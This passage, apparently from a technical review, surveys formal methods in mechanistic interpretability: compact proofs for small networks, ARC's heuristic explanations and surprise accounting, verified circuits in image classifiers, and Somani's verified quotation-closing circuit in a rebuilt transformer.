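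The team found that many of the networks whose proofs failed did not fit the explanation. Some, for instance, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Without the 45 networks that departed from the explanation in such ways, the average bound was 91.7%. The team decided what to exclude after seeing which proofs failed, so this figure may make the results look somewhat better than they are. Still, measuring accuracy alone could not have shown that these networks worked differently, since nearly all of them gave the right answer every time.

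The 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation. Every network did have the pattern it describes, and Wu and colleagues admit that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a program. Turning an explanation into a program is an informal step, and a different program might do better. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a poor bound as only weak evidence against it.

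Interventions, by contrast, can appear to support a false explanation. The original evidence for the coset explanation included experiments that altered the network's activations and observed the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network for which the explanation can't be true, and the results still seemed to support it.

### MLP layers and automation

Gross and colleagues' models had no MLP layers, which are harder to analyze. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied an MLP layer in networks that add two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers knew what this layer computed but had confirmed it only by running every input. Yip and colleagues showed that its 512 neurons approximate integrals like

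∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is a frequency that the network has learned. The right side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, as in a school calculus exercise.

The error depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve is, so a program can bound it without running the layer on every input. The computation required grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, rather than their product. However, the team set a modest standard for success, counting a bound as meaningful if the possible error was smaller than the quantity being approximated.

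*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for comparing explanations, treats compact proofs as a general way to assess explanations of a mechanism, regardless of how researchers found those explanations. In practice, each proof has required people to study one kind of model and write a program for it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), whose authors include Jason Gross, outlines a way to automate this work with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations in many layers as combinations of a few features.

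The proof treats each MLP neuron as if it responded to a single dominant feature and counts the influence of all other features as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the dominant feature supplied only 30% of the total influence on average. The team raised this to 80% by penalizing the other features during training, and reconstruction error rose by only 20%. But in the middle layer of a small story-writing model, the same penalty halved the share of the model's performance that the reconstruction preserved. The method gave meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model, which has 33 million parameters.

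### The case against proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, doubts that this approach can scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof must allow for every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those unrelated to the behavior in question. Showing that these interactions don't matter means proving an absence of structure, which is notoriously difficult. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but have no proof.

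ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, in which one assumes no structure except what someone has pointed out. In the example with 100 unexplained terms, ARC would treat the signs as random and conclude that the model is almost certainly right. If someone later showed that the signs tend to agree, the estimate would change. ARC applied this approach to one of the models that find the largest number, following roughly the same analysis as the cubic proof. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

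Without a proof, ARC needs another way to judge explanations. It proposed surprise accounting, which measures both the complexity of an explanation and what it leaves unexplained in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

One bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a fair coin toss. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight inputs and always outputs 1. Its two halves use the same inputs and feed a final OR gate.

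| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible inputs is as surprising as a coin toss that came up 1. An OR gate with random inputs outputs 1 three quarters of the time, so knowing about the final gate makes each result less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and reduces the total surprise by barely more than that. But combined with the last observation, it shows that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other, so the final OR must output 1.

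In this case the best explanation is also a proof. Surprise accounting can score explanations that aren't proofs too, and it allows that there may be little to explain. If a network has memorized a list of facts and no other explanation has lower total surprise, the list itself is a good enough explanation.

### Results since 2025

Trained networks have proved difficult to explain even by the looser standard. *AlgZoo* (January 2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes models that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC fully explained one with 10 parameters, and the explanation had a total surprise of about 40 bits. More than half of that came from two pairs of coefficients that were almost exactly equal. ARC considers an explanation complete if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model, and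 40 bits plausibly meets this test.

ARC thinks it more or less understands a model with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. In the larger model, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do, but couldn't use this to get a good estimate of the model's accuracy. One of these neurons computes the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent. Gross and colleagues obtained useful bounds for models nearly 20 times as large, so size isn't the only obstacle. Their models have a different architecture, and ARC is asking for a much more complete explanation.

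The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on a more practical target. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that an estimate based on a network's structure should be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. ARC hopes to do much better than sampling on rare events. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect the catastrophe, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three failures separately.

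The estimate depends on the failures being independent. If they always happen together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. A proof would have to show that the failures are independent, whereas ARC doesn't require its estimator to verify the explanation it receives. The explanation also doesn't have to make sense to people, and may be as large as the network.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reached its target for one class of networks, wide random MLPs, in May 2026. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarizes the result, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives the details. The method calculates each layer's averages, variances and more complex correlations from those of the previous layer, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256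 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training can create correlations that the method doesn't account for, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't yet extended it to trained networks in general. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

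Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, estimates in *Returning to ARC* that it has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every behavior of a network has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He points out that people have to run GPT-5.6 to learn how often it will solve simple, randomly generated math problems, because nobody can predict this by analyzing how the model works.

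### The reply from proof advocates

Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their method will work on large models, and say the answer depends largely on whether interpretability itself can scale. They see compact proofs as a way to measure understanding, so if a proof is long or its bound is weak, researchers probably don't understand the model well enough yet. The work on group networks supports this view, since failed proofs helped Wu and colleagues find gaps in their explanation.

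This doesn't fully answer ARC's objection. If some of the noise has no structure, there is nothing more to understand about it, and a proof must still allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues largely accept this, and suggest heuristic guarantees as a possible alternative to worst-case ones. The crosscoder team still hopes to shrink the errors by dividing the network's computation differently, for example by allowing several dominant features per neuron.

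## Image classifiers: circuits certified over continuous ranges of inputs

A compact proof guarantees that a whole network is accurate, but it doesn't establish that any particular part of the network can perform the task alone. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, presents a method that finds a circuit in an image-processing network and proves that the circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every image within a small distance of a few chosen ones.

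### The siamese encoding

Hadad and colleagues make a second copy of the network and hold everything outside the circuit at a constant value in that copy, usually zero. They feed the same image to the original and the copy, and treat the pair as one larger network, called a siamese encoding, that outputs the logits of both. A neural network verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs over a range of inputs, then tries to prove that the two sets of logits never differ by more than a tolerance δ.

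This is a hardware miter with a tolerance instead of exact equality. A counterexample is an image on which the outputs differ by more than δ. If the verifier runs out of time, the result is unknown. Pixel values are real numbers here, so even a tiny range contains infinitely many images, which can't all be checked one at a time.

### Three kinds of equivalence

Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, define several ways in which two networks f and g can be equivalent over a domain D:

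| Kind | Requirement for every x in D |
|---|---|
| Strict | f(x) = g(x) |
| Within a tolerance | The distance between f(x) and g(x) is less than δ |
| Top output | f and g give their highest score to the same class |

Strict equivalence is too demanding for most neural circuits, because leaving out a component with any effect breaks it. The other two kinds require close logits or matching labels, and neither implies the other. If one network gives "cat" and "dog" logits of 5.0 and 4.9, and another gives them 4.9 and 5.0, each logit differs by only 0.1, but the networks choose different labels. If the second network's logits were 50 and 4.9 instead, the labels would match, but the "cat" logits would differ by 45.

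Equivalence within a tolerance also isn't transitive. If three networks output 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and the tolerance is 1, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. Hardware engineers avoid this problem because they prove exact equivalence, so if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues checked equivalence much as a chip team would, by writing both networks as logical formulas and using a solver to search for an input on which their outputs differ. This method is exact, but it didn't scale to networks of the usual size for recognizing handwritten digits.

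### Why equivalence is hard to prove

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proved that deciding whether two networks are equivalent within a tolerance is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, whose neurons replace negative values with zero. If two networks aren't equivalent, a single input can show it, and anyone can check by running that input through both. The class coNP consists of problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly in this way. Nobody knows a kind of proof of equivalence that is always short. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would yield a fast method for every problem in the class, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proved the same for deciding whether two networks always have the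 same top output.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once we know which ones do which, the network is a linear function and easy to analyze. But the digit classifier that Hadad and colleagues used has 24 ReLUs, which allow 2²⁴, or about 17 million, combinations. The siamese pair can have up to 48, which allow about 280 trillion. Most of these combinations can't occur within a small range of images, but the verifier has to rule them out.

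This is a statement about the worst case and, as with the SAT problems behind hardware checks, it doesn't rule out a practical checker.

Finding the circuit is also hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of the problem are intractable, including finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. They distinguish local circuits, which are faithful on a finite list of known inputs, from global ones, which are faithful on every possible input. The certified circuits fall between the two, because they are certified over infinitely many images, all close to known ones.

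### How a verifier bounds a network

Verifiers calculate with ranges to avoid trying every combination of ReLUs being on or off. Given the range of inputs, the verifier works out the lowest and highest values that could reach each ReLU. If both are negative, the ReLU outputs zero. If both are positive, it passes its input through unchanged. If the range includes zero, the ReLU could be on or off, and the verifier has to approximate.

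Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. One network computes ReLU(2.1x) and the other ReLU(2x), for x between −1 and 1. The outputs really differ by at most 0.1, so the networks are equivalent within a tolerance of, say, 0.5. Whether a verifier can prove this depends on how it calculates the difference:

| Method | Bounds on the difference | Proved? |
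|---|---|---|
| Bound each output separately, then subtract | −2 to 2.1 | No |
| Enclose each ReLU between two parallel lines | −1.05 to 1.10 | No |
| Split the range at x = 0 | 0 to 0.1 | Yes |

The first method finds that one output is between 0 and 2.1 and the other between 0 and 2. These ranges don't reflect that both networks receive the same x, so the method has to allow for one output being at its highest while the other is at its lowest.

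The second method keeps x in the calculation. The first output always lies between 1.05x and 1.05x + 1.05, and the second between x and x + 1. Subtracting the second output from the first cancels most of the x term, so the difference lies between 0.05x − 1 and 0.05x + 1.05. These bounds are tighter, but still too loose to prove the claim.

The third method handles the negative and positive halves of the range separately. Both outputs are zero when x is negative, and the difference is exactly 0.1x when x is positive.

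A proof that uses loose bounds is still valid, but loose bounds can leave a true claim unproved. The bounds get looser in deeper networks, because a loose range in one layer makes more ReLUs in the next appear undecided. Splitting fixes this, but each split can double the number of cases. Proofs also tend to take longer as the tolerance gets tighter. In 2020, Paulsen and colleagues tested two leading verifiers on two identical networks joined together. One timed out after several hours without proving the networks equivalent, and the other couldn't have proved it in any amount of time. Their own tool, which tracks the difference between matching neurons layer by layer, finished in under a second.

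Hadad and colleagues used a general verifier called α,β-CROWN. It adjusts the slopes of the enclosing lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, and splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose. It won the field's annual contest in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Verifiers like this can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers are still a major challenge.

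The specialized tool in *Revisiting Differential Verification* also tracks differences, and it was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on pruned networks from particle physics. A neural circuit is a kind of pruned network, so the same approach might speed up siamese checks. But it relies on the two networks having similar weights, and a small circuit may differ too much from the full network.

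Rounding is also a problem here, as it is for compact proofs. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated a claim only if a small numerical tolerance was allowed, so one tool could correctly prove a claim while another received credit for refuting it, as Ladner and colleagues explain. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overrule another tool's proof only if it violates the claim without any tolerance when the organizers run it. The organizers acknowledge that the verdict can still depend on the software in very close cases.

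### Changes to the input

Let f_G(z) be the full network's output on image z, and f_C(z) the output when only circuit C runs normally. The circuit is robust to input changes if

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ

for every z within a distance ε of one of the chosen images, meaning that no pixel value differs by more than ε.

The team tested this on four networks. Three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), respectively. The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway. The digit network's components are neurons, and the other networks' components are filters, which detect small visual patterns. Each circuit covers three test images that the network had handled correctly. In the classification tasks, all three images come from the same class.

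The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove each component in turn, from the last layer to the first. It keeps a removal if the remaining circuit passes the test. The sampling version of the test uses only the three images, while the certified version calls the verifier at every step.

| Dataset | Components in network | Circuit size (sampling) | Robust (sampling) | Time (sampling) | Circuit size (certified) | Time (certified) |
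|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

On MNIST, sampling took 0.31 seconds per circuit, but only 19.2% of the resulting circuits were robust. The certified method took about 612 seconds per circuit, and 100% of its circuits were robust, both on MNIST and on the other datasets.

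The certified circuits reach 100% by construction, because the method removes a component only if the removal passes verification. The more informative results are that the certified circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones and that so many of the sampled ones fail. Size doesn't fully explain the failures, since for one traffic sign a sampled circuit with 35 filters failed while a certified circuit with 26 passed.

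The sampling method is a weak baseline, though, because it never tests altered images. It also removes as much as the tolerance allows, so its circuits probably end up close to the limit, where a tiny change can make them exceed it. Testing a few hundred altered images at each step would have made the comparison fairer and still required much less computation than a proof.

The results depend heavily on ε, which was 0.01 for MNIST, where pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. At 0.005, 46% of the sampled circuits were robust. At 0.05, none were, and the certified circuits grew to 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons.

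The tolerance is also generous. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was 2.0, which can change the odds of the correct class by a factor of about 7.4 if the other logits stay the same. For traffic signs it was 5.0, a factor of nearly 150. In the classification tasks, the main test compares only the logit of the correct class. Suppose the full network gives the correct digit a logit of 8 and its nearest rival a logit of 5, while the circuit gives them 6.5 and 9. The circuit passes because the correct digit's logit has changed by only 1.5, even though the circuit chooses the wrong digit.

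The team tried two other criteria on MNIST. When all ten logits had to stay within 4.0, the certified circuits averaged 28.1 neurons. When the winning class had to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, they averaged 12.0, and 73% of the sampled circuits passed. The second criterion is closer to equivalence of the top output, but it ignores the other eight classes, any of which could overtake both the winner and the runner-up.

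### Changes to the patched values

All these results depend on setting the rest of the network to zero. To avoid relying on one arbitrary value, Hadad and colleagues also define robustness to patching. The circuit runs on a fixed image x, while the components outside it take the values they would have on another image z. The circuit is robust if its output stays within δ of the full network's output on x for every z in a continuous range.

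In this version of the siamese encoding, the two copies have separate inputs. One copy runs on z and passes its activations to the parts of the other copy outside the circuit. The verifier searches over every z in the range.

| Dataset | Zero patching: size, robust | Mean patching: size, robust | Certified: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0, 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6, 5,409 s |
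| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3, 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4, 176 s |

The certified circuits are again 100% robust, but on CIFAR-10 they contain about 66 of the network's 72 filters, so they hardly simplify it. The team also excluded cases in which the verifier timed out while testing an ordinary circuit. These made up 31% of all cases on CIFAR-10, so the true robustness rate for zero patching there is between 32% and 63%, depending on how they would have turned out.

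This test is weaker than it may appear, because z is always close to x. If z equals x, every component outside the circuit has its normal value, and the patched network is the full network. Even an empty circuit passes if the full network's output changes by no more than δ across the range. In a later experiment on MNIST, the search once removed every component, and the team excluded the result as vacuous. Causal scrubbing, by contrast, can take its replacement values from very different inputs.

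Widening the range makes the test harder. On MNIST, the certified circuits grew from 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 23.2 at 0.05.

### Four kinds of minimality

A small circuit is easier to study, but "minimal" can mean several things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates four of them with a toy network that has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

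v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂

v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six. Any value XOR itself is 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its components equals x₂ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | v₁, v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
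| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Each example meets its own requirement and those above it, but not those below. In the first, v₆ is unnecessary, but removing v₁ leaves an output of 0. In the second, removing only v₂ leaves nothing to cancel v₃, but the circuit would still work with both removed. The third works because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂. It needs both parts, but v₁ alone gives the same output. The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit, v₁ to v₅, is also locally minimal.

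Stronger guarantees generally require more checks. Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimality partly because a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit quickly, with about 6 checks for a network of 34 components. Trying to remove each component once takes 34 checks, and repeating this until no more can be removed may take several hundred.

Even the repeated search can stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. In the toy network, one component would be enough, but the search removes v₆ and then stops with five, v₁ to v₅, because every further removal would leave some component without its partner.

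The search gets stuck because adding a component can break a faithful circuit. The circuit containing only v₁ is faithful. Adding v₂ changes the output to x₂ XOR x₁, which is wrong, and then adding v₃ corrects it. The same can happen in real networks when one component offsets another, as GPT-2's negative name movers do. If faithfulness were monotonic, meaning that adding components never broke a faithful circuit, a single pass through the components would find a subset-minimal circuit.

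Hadad and colleagues prove that if the test demands both kinds of robustness at once, monotonicity holds under two conditions. First, the range of images that supply patched values must include the range of input images. Adding a component to the circuit then replaces its patched value with its normal one, which the test has already covered. Second, any combination of activations from different images in the range must be possible on a single image.

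The second condition is very restrictive. In the toy network, v₂ and v₃ always have the same value, so no single input can make one of them 1 and the other 0. Monotonicity then fails under the stricter test too. The circuit v₁ passes, since the patched values of the other components still cancel. But if we add v₂, it takes its value from the current input while v₃ takes its value from a different one, so they may no longer cancel. In a layered network, the first layer's activations determine the second's, so few real networks could satisfy the condition exactly. This makes the guarantee of subset-minimality doubtful in practice, but doesn't affect the proofs of robustness.

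To find the smallest circuit, the team searched for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal makes the network stop agreeing with the intact network. If monotonicity holds, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest collection of components that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. On MNIST, the team tested groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of checks per image. An incomplete list of blocking sets still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size, and in some runs the ordinary search had already found a circuit of that size.

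### No algorithm to check

The siamese comparison checks a circuit against the full network it came from, which serves as the specification. The certificate proves that a set of neurons or filters reproduces the network's output within the tolerance near three images. Like the faithfulness score of GPT-2's name circuit, it doesn't depend on any description of what the components do, so the verifier has no human-readable algorithm to check.

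Hadad and colleagues examined a few components informally. In a photograph of a bird, most of the alteration they tested fell below the bird's outline. The sampled and certified circuits shared three first-layer filters, all of which responded negatively or weakly to that area. The certified circuit had one extra first-layer filter, which responded strongly there. The researchers suggest that this filter may help stabilize the signal, but this is an interpretation of one picture and isn't part of the proof.

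Each circuit is specific to its own three images, so the method also doesn't produce a single circuit for recognizing, say, a 7. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a related problem by repeatedly running a circuit-finding method on random parts of a dataset to certify that the choice of components is stable when the examples change. This makes a circuit less likely to be an artifact of the chosen images, but it doesn't bound the difference between the circuit's output and the network's.

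Checking an algorithm would require putting a program on one side of the comparison, as researchers did for a rebuilt model that closes quotation marks.

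## Closing quotation marks: an exact proof after the model was rebuilt

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026), an independent researcher, proved that a circuit in a language model agrees with a program on every prompt in a declared list. This is probably the closest neural counterpart to a hardware equivalence check so far, but he had to change the model a great deal first.

The model's main task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. A second task is the same but uses square and curly brackets.

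### Four properties

Let C be the circuit, run with every connection outside it set to zero. For a prompt x, let d(C, x) be the one of the two candidate tokens that gets the higher logit from C. Let P be the specification, a program that returns the right token, and let D be the declared domain.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the program | d(C, x) = P(x) for every x in D |
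| Invariance | d(C, x) = d(C, x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the words inside the quotation |
| Edge necessity | For every edge e in C, removing e changes the choice on at least one x in D |
| Robustness | For every x in D, the choice stays the same if each number in the final residual vector changes by at most ε |

An edge is a connection between two components. Edge necessity is a form of local minimality, so a smaller circuit might still work. Robustness means tolerating changes to a vector inside the model, not changes to the text.

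All four properties cover only the two candidate tokens. Suppose a prompt needs a double mark, and a circuit gives the double mark a logit of 5, the single mark 3 and the word "the" 12. The circuit passes, although a model with those logits would write "the".

Somani first tried the method on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Each task had only 128 possible inputs. A three-edge circuit passed all four checks for quotation marks, as did a six-edge circuit for brackets. When he retrained the same design, however, the robustness check returned "unknown" for both tasks because of a normalization step he had designed to be easy for solvers. The step was made of linear pieces, and his method could prove robustness only if a small change to the vector never crossed from one piece to another. On half the inputs, a small change could cross, though he found none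 that altered the answer. A version retrained without normalization passed.

### Making a larger model easier to analyze

Somani then trained a model the size of GPT-2 small, with two substitutions. GPT-2 turns attention scores into weights using softmax, which involves exponentials. Somani replaced it with sparsemax, which subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −1, softmax gives weights of about 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08. Sparsemax subtracts 0.3 and gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. He also replaced the curved function in GPT-2's MLP neurons with LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant.

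Both replacements are piecewise linear, as ReLU is, which makes them easier for a solver. They raised the model's loss from 3.134 to 3.197.

Layer normalization was a bigger obstacle. At 25 places in the model, it subtracts the average of a vector's components from each component, then divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. This requires a square root and a division, and because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, each component affects how much all the others are scaled. Somani's piecewise-linear substitute raised the loss by 0.184 when he trained a large model with it.

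Training with layer normalization and removing it afterwards turned out to work better. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) had done this for the whole GPT-2 family in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replace the standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over many tokens, which makes the step linear. Replacing it everywhere at once ruins the model, so they replace it in one place at a time and train the model a little in between. The loss of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, rose by only about 0.03 on most of their test text. On one unfiltered dataset, its average loss jumped from 2.4 to 130 while the median barely changed, apparently because the altered model was far too confident about a handful of sequences.

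Removing normalization also makes ordinary interpretability more exact. In GPT-2 small, a common shortcut for estimating an attention head's direct effect on the logits was off by about half the true effect. Baroni and colleagues found that the shortcut had no error once normalization was removed.

Somani applied the same approach to his model over 5,000 training steps, and the loss rose by just 0.0087.

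### Circuits that were almost exact

With this model, Somani looked for exact circuits in the usual way, by removing connections and keeping the smallest circuit that still did the task. He chose each circuit on one set of prompts and then tested it once on a fresh set. After a test, the fresh prompts joined the set for choosing the next circuit, so he never tested on prompts he had already seen. (He had thrown out a pilot dataset after discovering that its 128 prompts were 16 templates repeated eight times.)

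| Round | Prompts for choosing the circuit | Fresh prompts | Quotation circuit agreed on | Bracket circuit agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

Even 255 out of 256 (99.6%) isn't enough to support a universal claim. The bracket circuit in round A was perfect on the prompts used to choose it but missed nine of the fresh prompts.

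The bracket circuit finally became exact in round C, but only by keeping 340 edges and all 144 attention heads, so it doesn't explain much. The quotation circuit had 17 edges in that round and failed on one prompt, although circuits for the same task had twice passed 256 fresh prompts. That failure isn't surprising, because 256 passes in a row support only a failure rate below about 1.2%.

Both tasks need the same algorithm, which finds the opening mark and copies its type, so a more complicated algorithm can't explain the difference in circuit size. Somani concludes that the difference depends on how the trained network happens to spread each behavior across its parts. If he is right, researchers can't tell from a task's simplicity whether it has a small exact circuit.

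### Replacing attention with a program

Somani then stopped looking for an exact circuit and tried to build one instead. He combined the 768 and 512 prompts from round C into a fixed list of 1,280, half needing one kind of quotation mark and half the other, and made this list the declared domain.

Attention was the remaining obstacle. A head multiplies queries by keys to determine where to attend. Both depend on the input, so a solver has to handle products of unknowns, which is much harder than handling weighted sums. The resulting formulas were intractable for a model of this width.

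Somani used programs to choose where the two heads in the quotation circuit attend, and left the network's weights to copy information. Each program is a simple rule about token identities and positions. A rule might be to attend to the latest quotation mark. For any prompt, the rule fixes the attention weights, so everything else the head does is linear. An automatic search tried possible rules for each head and accepted one only if it reproduced the relevant choices on all 1,280 prompts.

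*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) also replaces attention with programs, but under a much looser standard. The researchers had a language model write Python programs that imitate the attention patterns of heads in several models, then ranked the programs by how much their patterns overlap with the real ones. In GPT-2 the best programs had an average overlap of 69%. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 16% in the best case. But some of those heads hardly mattered. In one model, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs worked no better than deleting them.

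Somani's standard is stricter about the head's answer, but it doesn't require the attention patterns to match, because different patterns can lead to the same choice.

### Bypasses, new and old

With the programs installed, the full model got 23 of the 1,280 prompts wrong, so it needed some retraining. But retraining can teach a network to do the task without the programs. This happened even in the 8,000-parameter model. Its answers recovered, but it had learned to bypass the programs. When Somani penalized the bypass, the mechanism moved to another head, and he had to replace that head too.

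In the larger model, two 10,000-step attempts failed to make every answer correct. A further attempt succeeded, but Somani could then delete the programs without changing any of the model's choices, so a proof about them would have been correct though almost irrelevant to the model's behavior.

His solution was to freeze every weight outside the two program heads and train only the weights they use to copy information. Suppose someone then deletes both heads. Every weight that training changed disappears with them, so what is left is identical to what would have been left before training:

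(trained model without the heads) = (untrained model without the heads)

If the remaining network can still answer a prompt, it could already do so before the training began, so training can't have created a new bypass. This argument requires no solver and holds for every possible input, not just the 1,280 prompts. Training only two numbers, the strength of each head's output, was enough to get all 1,280 prompts right, but Somani kept a version with more trained weights because its perplexity was slightly lower.

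The model had a large bypass from the start, and freezing the weights doesn't remove it. When Somani deleted the two original heads before installing any programs, the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly (98.1%). The finished model gets the same score without its program heads, so the full model needs them for only 24 prompts. When he deleted the whole extracted circuit, the model answered 710 prompts correctly, not much better than guessing, so the bypass presumably shares some of the circuit's remaining parts.

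Redundancy like this is common in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how another attention layer increases its effect to compensate when researchers disable one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation across models of several families and sizes, although it is usually incomplete and varies a lot between prompts. They traced part of it to the final layer normalization, which rescales the remaining signal after a head is removed. Normalization can't explain the redundancy here, because Somani's model has none.

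In his essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Somani argues that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, because formal search would find a counterexample if there were a bypass. But checking his four properties can't reveal the bypass, which is outside the circuit, because they describe the circuit with everything else switched off. Somani found the bypass by ordinary ablation.

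He had also planned to require that each program head be necessary by itself. One head failed because deleting it changed no answers, and he dropped the requirement. He reasoned that training shouldn't be expected to make a head necessary if it wasn't necessary in the original model. That seems fair, but he did relax the standard after seeing the result.

### The verified circuit

When Somani extracted the circuit again using all 1,280 prompts, the unnecessary head dropped out. The final circuit has three edges:

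embedding → MLP layer 0 → program head → logits

It agrees with the specification on all 1,280 prompts and passes the other three checks. The whole verification took 66.61 seconds. With his earlier method, just preparing the formulas for one prompt took about 494 seconds, so preparing them for all 1,280 would have taken about a week.

The verifier is fast because it handles one prompt at a time. Once the prompt is known, the program fixes the attention weights, and exact arithmetic determines whether each LeakyReLU receives a positive or a negative number. The circuit then reduces to two fractions, one for each candidate token, and the verifier only has to check which is larger.

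The circuit is more complex than "three edges" suggests, because an edge can lead into a whole layer. The formulas for a single prompt included 9,216 conditions for LeakyReLUs in MLP layer 0. The proof accounts for all of them, but nobody has explained what those neurons do. The attention program is the only internal part of the circuit that a person can read as an algorithm.

The result also applies only to the rebuilt model. It doesn't show that the original attention head followed the program's rule, or that the original model contained a circuit with three edges. Installing the programs made the model only modestly worse on the one measure Somani reports, with perplexity rising from 24.7 to 25.6. He has not verified a bracket circuit at this scale.

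### The robustness radius

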